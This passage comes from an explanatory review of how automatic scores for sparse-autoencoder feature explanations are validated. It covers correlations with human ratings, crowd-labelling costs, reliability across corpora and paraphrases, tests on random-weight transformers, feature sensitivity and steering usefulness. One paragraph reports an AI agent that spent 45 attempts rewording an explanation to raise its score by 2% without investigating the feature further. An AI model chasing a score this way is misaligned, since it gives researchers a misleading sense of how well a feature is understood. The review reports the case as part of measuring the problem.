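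Liu and colleagues deliberately chose features with low, middle and high automatic scores for their human study. Such a sample tends to produce higher correlations than a random one, because features with widely spaced scores are easier to rank. When a second language model rescored all the eligible explanations from a larger set of 250 features, its scores had a correlation of only 0.65 with the first model's. The human study also tested a new score for a new kind of explanation, so it provides little evidence about detection or fuzzing.

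### The cost and noise of crowd ratings

These studies are small because human ratings are expensive, and cheap ones contain many errors. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimated that having three crowdworkers label every image in a set would cost about $600 per explanation of a vision model's neuron. They wanted these labels to measure the correlation, across the whole set, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept in its explanation.

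The workers also made mistakes 13% of the time, even on clear concepts such as lizards. These mistakes matter a lot when the concept is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on lizards and nothing else, and 100 of 10,000 images contain a lizard. A worker with a 13% error rate would mark 87 of the 100, but also 1,287 images with no lizard. The correlation between the neuron and the labels would be about 0.21, although the explanation is perfect. A majority vote among three workers who make independent mistakes would raise it only to 0.39.

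Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost to $0.72 per explanation, with 90 images and two workers per image. They did this in two ways:

- **Choosing informative images.** They mostly showed workers images that strongly activated the neuron and that SigLIP, a model that matches images to text, judged likely to contain the concept. They then reweighted the results to correct for this choice. This cut the number of labels by a factor of about 30.
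- **Combining answers with Bayes' rule.** If a concept appears in 1% of images, one "yes" from a worker with a 13% error rate raises the probability that it is present to just 6%, and two raise it to 31%. Using SigLIP's estimate for each image in place of the flat 1% cut the number of ratings by a further factor of about five.

They spent $720 on human evaluations of 1,000 explanations, written by five methods for 100 neurons in each of two models. They report that the human results ranked the methods in much the same order as an automatic score based on SigLIP. In one model the orders were identical. In the other, the Spearman correlation between them was 0.9 when they used SigLIP's estimates to interpret the human answers, and 0.7 when they didn't. The 0.7 is the fairer test, because SigLIP also produced the automatic score. With only five methods, neither correlation is precise, and a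 ranking of methods doesn't show whether the score can rank individual neurons.

In the studies of language models too, a score may track a careful person's judgment better than the reported correlation suggests, because the human ratings are noisy. Averaging over more raters reduces the noise, but it doesn't remove mistakes that they all make, such as accepting an explanation that is too broad.

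### Scoring explanations that people wrote

Researchers can also reverse the comparison by having people write the explanations and scoring them automatically. If a score tracks human understanding, explanations that people write carefully should score well.

In 2023, Bills and colleagues reported that even GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. A year later, EleutherAI described the explanations of people and language models as similar, and in a test on 100 features, people had a clear lead only on simulation. Parkhamchuk and Payne then found the reverse of the 2023 result. They asked interpretability researchers to explain 27 features from Gemma 2 2B, and compared their explanations with those from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring explanations, and from an AI agent that could run experiments on a feature before explaining it.

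| Explanations by | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paulo and colleagues (medians)** | | | | |
| People | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| **Parkhamchuk and Payne (means)** | | | | |
| People | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.86 | not tested |
| Agent | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.88 | not tested |
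| Delphi | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 | not tested |

One possible reason for the low human scores is that models have become better at explaining features. Some evidence for this comes from vision models. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study that tested MAIA, an agent built on GPT-4V, on artificial neurons whose correct explanations were known. Human judges slightly preferred MAIA's explanations to those written by people.

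But that can't account for all of the gap in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study. For one feature, Delphi's explanation was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human explanation, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. A scorer that applied the human explanation correctly would accept every text that fits Delphi's version, plus a few that contain the other two phrases. Those phrases are too rare in random text to cause many false alarms, so the 38-point drop must come mostly from the scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, misapplying the longer explanation.

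Another human explanation, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. An uninformative explanation should score about 50%, so scores this far below chance suggest that something went wrong when the scorer applied this one. Embedding scores, which don't require the scorer to apply a rule, were nearly the same for human explanations as for Delphi's.

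The researchers also had a different task, which was to cover weak activations and edge cases, set clear boundaries, and mention any effect on the model's output. One researcher wrote that a feature anticipates a next token related to applications. This explanation scored 55% on detection, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input, because detection doesn't measure whether an explanation is right about the output. In *C2R*, by contrast, annotators had to write a single sentence of at most 30 words, and their predictions closely matched GPT-5-mini's.

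Detection and fuzzing therefore seem likely to favor short rules that a language model can easily apply, and to miss some of what researchers want from an explanation. It is less clear how much they miss, because Parkhamchuk and Payne judged the human explanations to be better by their own criteria, which is weaker evidence than blind ratings from outsiders would be. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote the automatic explanations that it scored, which may have given those explanations an advantage.

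Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features may limit the scores, since many have no clean one-sentence explanation. The human results are poor evidence for this, because low scores don't show how well the features can be explained if the scorer couldn't use the explanations.

The correlation of 0.69 between fuzzing and human ratings comes from explanations that a model wrote without optimizing them for the score. It could be lower for explanations selected or rewritten to score well. On one feature, the agent spent 45 attempts rewording its explanation to gain 2% on the score, without investigating the feature any further. It also rarely used its tool for testing effects on the output, which didn't help its score. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring explanation beat both the agent and Delphi.

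## Controlled tests of what the scores respond to

To find out what makes a score go up or down, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the wording of an explanation, and measure how far the score moves. A correlation with human ratings doesn't show this. A good score should change when a feature is easier or harder to understand, and hardly at all otherwise.

### Scoring the same features again

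In a wide-ranging test of reliability, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, computed four scores for features of two language models: Pythia-160M, which is very small, and Apertus-8B, a multilingual model from Switzerland. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment, and repeated the scoring while varying one of four things:

- the corpus, which was either the Pile (the mixed text used to train the SAEs), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code
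- the random draw of ten example texts from the 100 that activated the feature most strongly
- the explainer, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the explanation, with three paraphrases of each original

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of stable differences between features, and σ²_within is the variance of repeated scores for the same feature. If both standard deviations are 0.1, the ICC is 0.5. By the usual convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and 0.75 or more is good. The table gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

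| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Detection scores were the most stable overall, although they were also unreliable when the corpus or the draw changed. Fuzzing scores were unreliable throughout, even when only the wording changed. Simulation scores were stable under new wording but had no measurable reliability under redraws. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

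A low ICC across corpora may reflect a real difference in how easy a feature is to understand in different kinds of text, rather than a flaw in the score. For example, the explainer described one feature as bacteria and infections when given text from the Pile, and as computer viruses when given code. But scores also disagreed between the Pile and C4, and this explanation is much weaker there because both are general collections.

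Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs. Of the variance that they traced to the design and the four choices above, the design accounted for at most 3%, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15% and the corpus for 46%. These percentages come from the paper's appendix and differ a little from those in its main text, but for every score the four choices together account for more of the variance than the design does. So when two papers use different procedures, a difference between their scores is weak evidence of a difference between their SAEs. The scores may still be sensitive to design, since the three designs may be about equally interpretable, as the two studies in the Gemma Scope report also suggested.

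A stable average can hide large changes in which features score highest. The mean detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the five draws, but the published overlap figures imply that, on average, fewer than one of the ten highest-scoring features in one draw was among the top ten in another. With new wording, about nine of the ten stayed the same. A researcher choosing the most interpretable features to study could therefore get an almost entirely different list after redrawing the examples.

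The average simulation scores also varied between draws. On Pythia, they were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 in the five draws. If the examples had been chosen at random independently for each feature, averages over about 240 features should have differed by only a few hundredths. The averages on Apertus were close to those on Pythia in every draw: 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something besides the features must have changed between draws. One possibility is that a shared random seed selected the same positions in every feature's list of top examples.

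The ICC for redraws counts a shift in all the scores as unreliability, even if the features keep their order. Simulation is still unreliable when these common shifts are excluded. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations then gives it an ICC of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus.

A more likely cause is the small amount of data behind each score. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but with the prompt in its appendix, the model gives only one number per text. If the true correlation is zero, an estimate from ten texts has a standard error of about 0.33, and one from 20 texts about 0.23. Within a draw, the simulation scores on Pythia had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35, so chance alone could explain most of the differences between features. Bills and colleagues used hundreds of predictions per neuron, taken from ten 64-token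 excerpts, so their version may well be more stable.

### Can an unreliable score agree with people?

Van der Ben and colleagues say they tested reliability, not validity, but low reliability also limits how well a score can correlate with human ratings. If the errors in the two measures are independent, their expected correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The higher of the two reliability values for fuzzing under rewording was 0.27, which limits the correlation to √0.27 ≈ 0.52 even if the human ratings are perfectly reliable. But in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.69 with human ratings, which would require a reliability of at least 0.69² ≈ 0.48. The lower end of the approximate 95% interval, 0.55, would still require at least 0.30.

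The number of texts could account for much of the conflict. For detection, van der Ben and colleagues used ten activating and ten non-activating texts per feature, and the fuzzing scores they print for individual features also move in steps of 0.05, as they would with 20 judgments. The main experiments by Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts. If a test has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of one that is k times as long:

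R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

For R = 0.25 and k = 10, the formula gives 0.77, which raises the ceiling to 0.88. It assumes that a new wording changes the scorer's answers on different texts independently. If a paraphrase makes the scorer stricter on every text, adding texts won't help.

The two studies also handled wording differently. In Paulo and colleagues' study, the raters and the scorer were given the same single wording of each explanation. An awkward phrase that confused both would have lowered both sets of scores and so strengthened the correlation. In the paraphrase experiment, the effect of such a phrase counts as error.

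The fuzzing scores in the reliability study also varied little between features. They averaged between 0.51 and 0.57, close to the chance level of 0.5. In the redraw experiment, their standard deviation across features was about 0.04 or 0.05, which is one step on the scale. When nearly all features get the same score, even a small amount of noise produces a low ICC. By comparison, Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76 for real explanations and 0.51 for random ones, with the middle half of the real ones between 0.67 and 0.86.

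It is unclear why fuzzing worked so poorly in the later study, because no experiment separates the possible causes. One is that the study's explainer saw only ten examples, all from the top of the activation range, while Paulo and colleagues normally showed theirs 40 from the whole range. But in their own tests, cutting the number to ten lowered the median fuzzing score only from 0.76 to 0.73, and using only top examples lowered it by about as much. The scorer, the models, and the prompt could also have contributed. The later study's prompt, as printed, has no worked examples, while Paulo and colleagues' prompt has several.

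The two results are compatible only because reliability depends on the whole procedure, not just on the use of fuzzing. An ICC of about 0.25 doesn't refute the 0.69 correlation with human raters, but someone who runs fuzzing on 20 texts with a different prompt can't assume that correlation still applies.

### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Another way to test a score is to apply it to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. The random baseline in *Jumping Ahead* was instead a random SAE on a trained language model.

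The experiment used three random versions of each model. One had the weights from before training. Another had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The last was the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control, the experiment ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so a word never had the same vector twice. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing.

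In the largest model, the fuzzing results for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control was near chance. Detection results were similar. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap in single-layer models.

This is less strange than it sounds, because a random network still receives real text. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sparse sum x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z contains their strengths, most of them zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

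Wx = (WD)z

Only the directions change, not the strengths, so an SAE may still find a direction for each common word. Real layers do more than multiply matrices, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve this sparse structure or also add to it.

The example features they print from the random models fit this account. One fires on "trainers", another on "papers", and others on "small" and "tasks". To check this more broadly, they measured the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low when a feature fires on only one or two. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, but not in the random ones. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and a high fuzzing score, so they fired on many different words and still had a good explanation, but averaging the scores hides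 this difference between the trained and random models.

Whether the metrics have failed, as the paper's title suggests, depends on their purpose. A person who saw a feature fire on "small" in every example would probably call it interpretable, so a proxy for human judgment should give it a high score. People might even rate such features higher than the metrics do, because the explainer often missed the obvious pattern. For example, it described the feature for "small" as adjectives of size or nouns for things whose size the text describes. The result would count against the proxy if people could not make sense of features that scored well, but Heap and colleagues collected no human ratings.

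Their experiment does undermine the inference from "this feature is interpretable" to "the model learned this concept". Even a perfect proxy for human judgment would not justify that inference, since a person can also understand a feature that reflects only the input. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones, only that high average scores don't show that they find more.

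### Behavior that the scores miss

Scores can also fail to reflect parts of a feature's behavior, depending on which texts the explainer and the scorer see. Paulo and colleagues compared explanations written from a feature's strongest activations with explanations written from its whole range of activations. One feature's strongest examples led to an explanation about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range showed that it also fires on "buff" and the name Buffy. The broader explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrow one. Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature, but they missed more of its weak activations.

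Sampling examples from across the activation range does not always produce a better explanation. For a feature about food, it led to a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. The explanation from top examples scored 0.89 on both. Over more than 500 features, though, sampling across the range raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.77. Paulo and colleagues note that testing only on the strongest activations would not have revealed this difference. In such a test, the "buffer" explanation could get an excellent score, and so could a person who had seen only the same examples.

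Texts that resemble a feature's activating contexts but fail to activate it are harder to find. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples of a feature and had it write ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those texts that activate it. They tested 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, excluding any that fired too rarely or often stopped firing when the surrounding text was shortened.

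Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with an automatic score based on explanations. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The correlation is low partly because the scores span a narrow range, with about two thirds of the features at or above 0.9, and because a measure that uses ten texts is noisy. Some features also had high sensitivity but a low score, which Tian and colleagues attribute mainly to errors in the automatic score.

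A feature might also seem insensitive because GPT-4.1-mini wrote unsuitable texts, so the researchers had annotators judge texts without knowing their source. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. People would evidently have expected the feature to activate on most of the generated texts it missed.

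One known cause of low sensitivity, where a feature fails to fire on texts that fit its description, is feature absorption. For example, a general feature for mathematics may not fire on algebra because a more specific feature fires instead. Detection rarely catches this because its random negatives seldom include texts about algebra. People who only read activating examples wouldn't notice either, and would probably call the feature interpretable. The automatic score may therefore be a good proxy for their opinion even though both are misleading about when the feature fires. This matters if, for instance, a feature that seems to represent harmful requests fires on only some of them. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity was lower on average in wider SAEs, so the problem may grow as researchers train larger ones.

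Scores based on activating texts also don't measure what a feature causes. According to Paulo and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that such scores are a poor guide to whether an explanation predicts the effect of changing a neuron. Paulo and colleagues' own intervention scores instead test separate explanations of each feature's effect on the output. These scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B and little correlation in early layers, where all the intervention scores were low. The evidence for a trade-off is weak, but a high fuzzing score clearly doesn't guarantee that a feature has an effect people can describe. Unlike the average scores in Heap and colleagues' study, the intervention scores did distinguish real features from a random baseline, although that baseline was a random SAE and not a random language model.

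High scores are also only a weak guide to whether an SAE is useful for steering (adding a feature's direction to the model's activations to change what it writes). *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 SAEs on three language models, using a detection-like score for interpretability and a language model's ratings of the steered text for steering. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ_b) was 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs and roughly zero or negative among the densest. Selecting the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token improved steering, but the percentage improvement had almost no correlation with interpretability (−0.07). An SAE that starts with a low steering score has more room for a large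 percentage gain, so this result doesn't mean that the most interpretable SAEs steered worse after selection. The study also compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a high score helps to pick out individual features that steer well.
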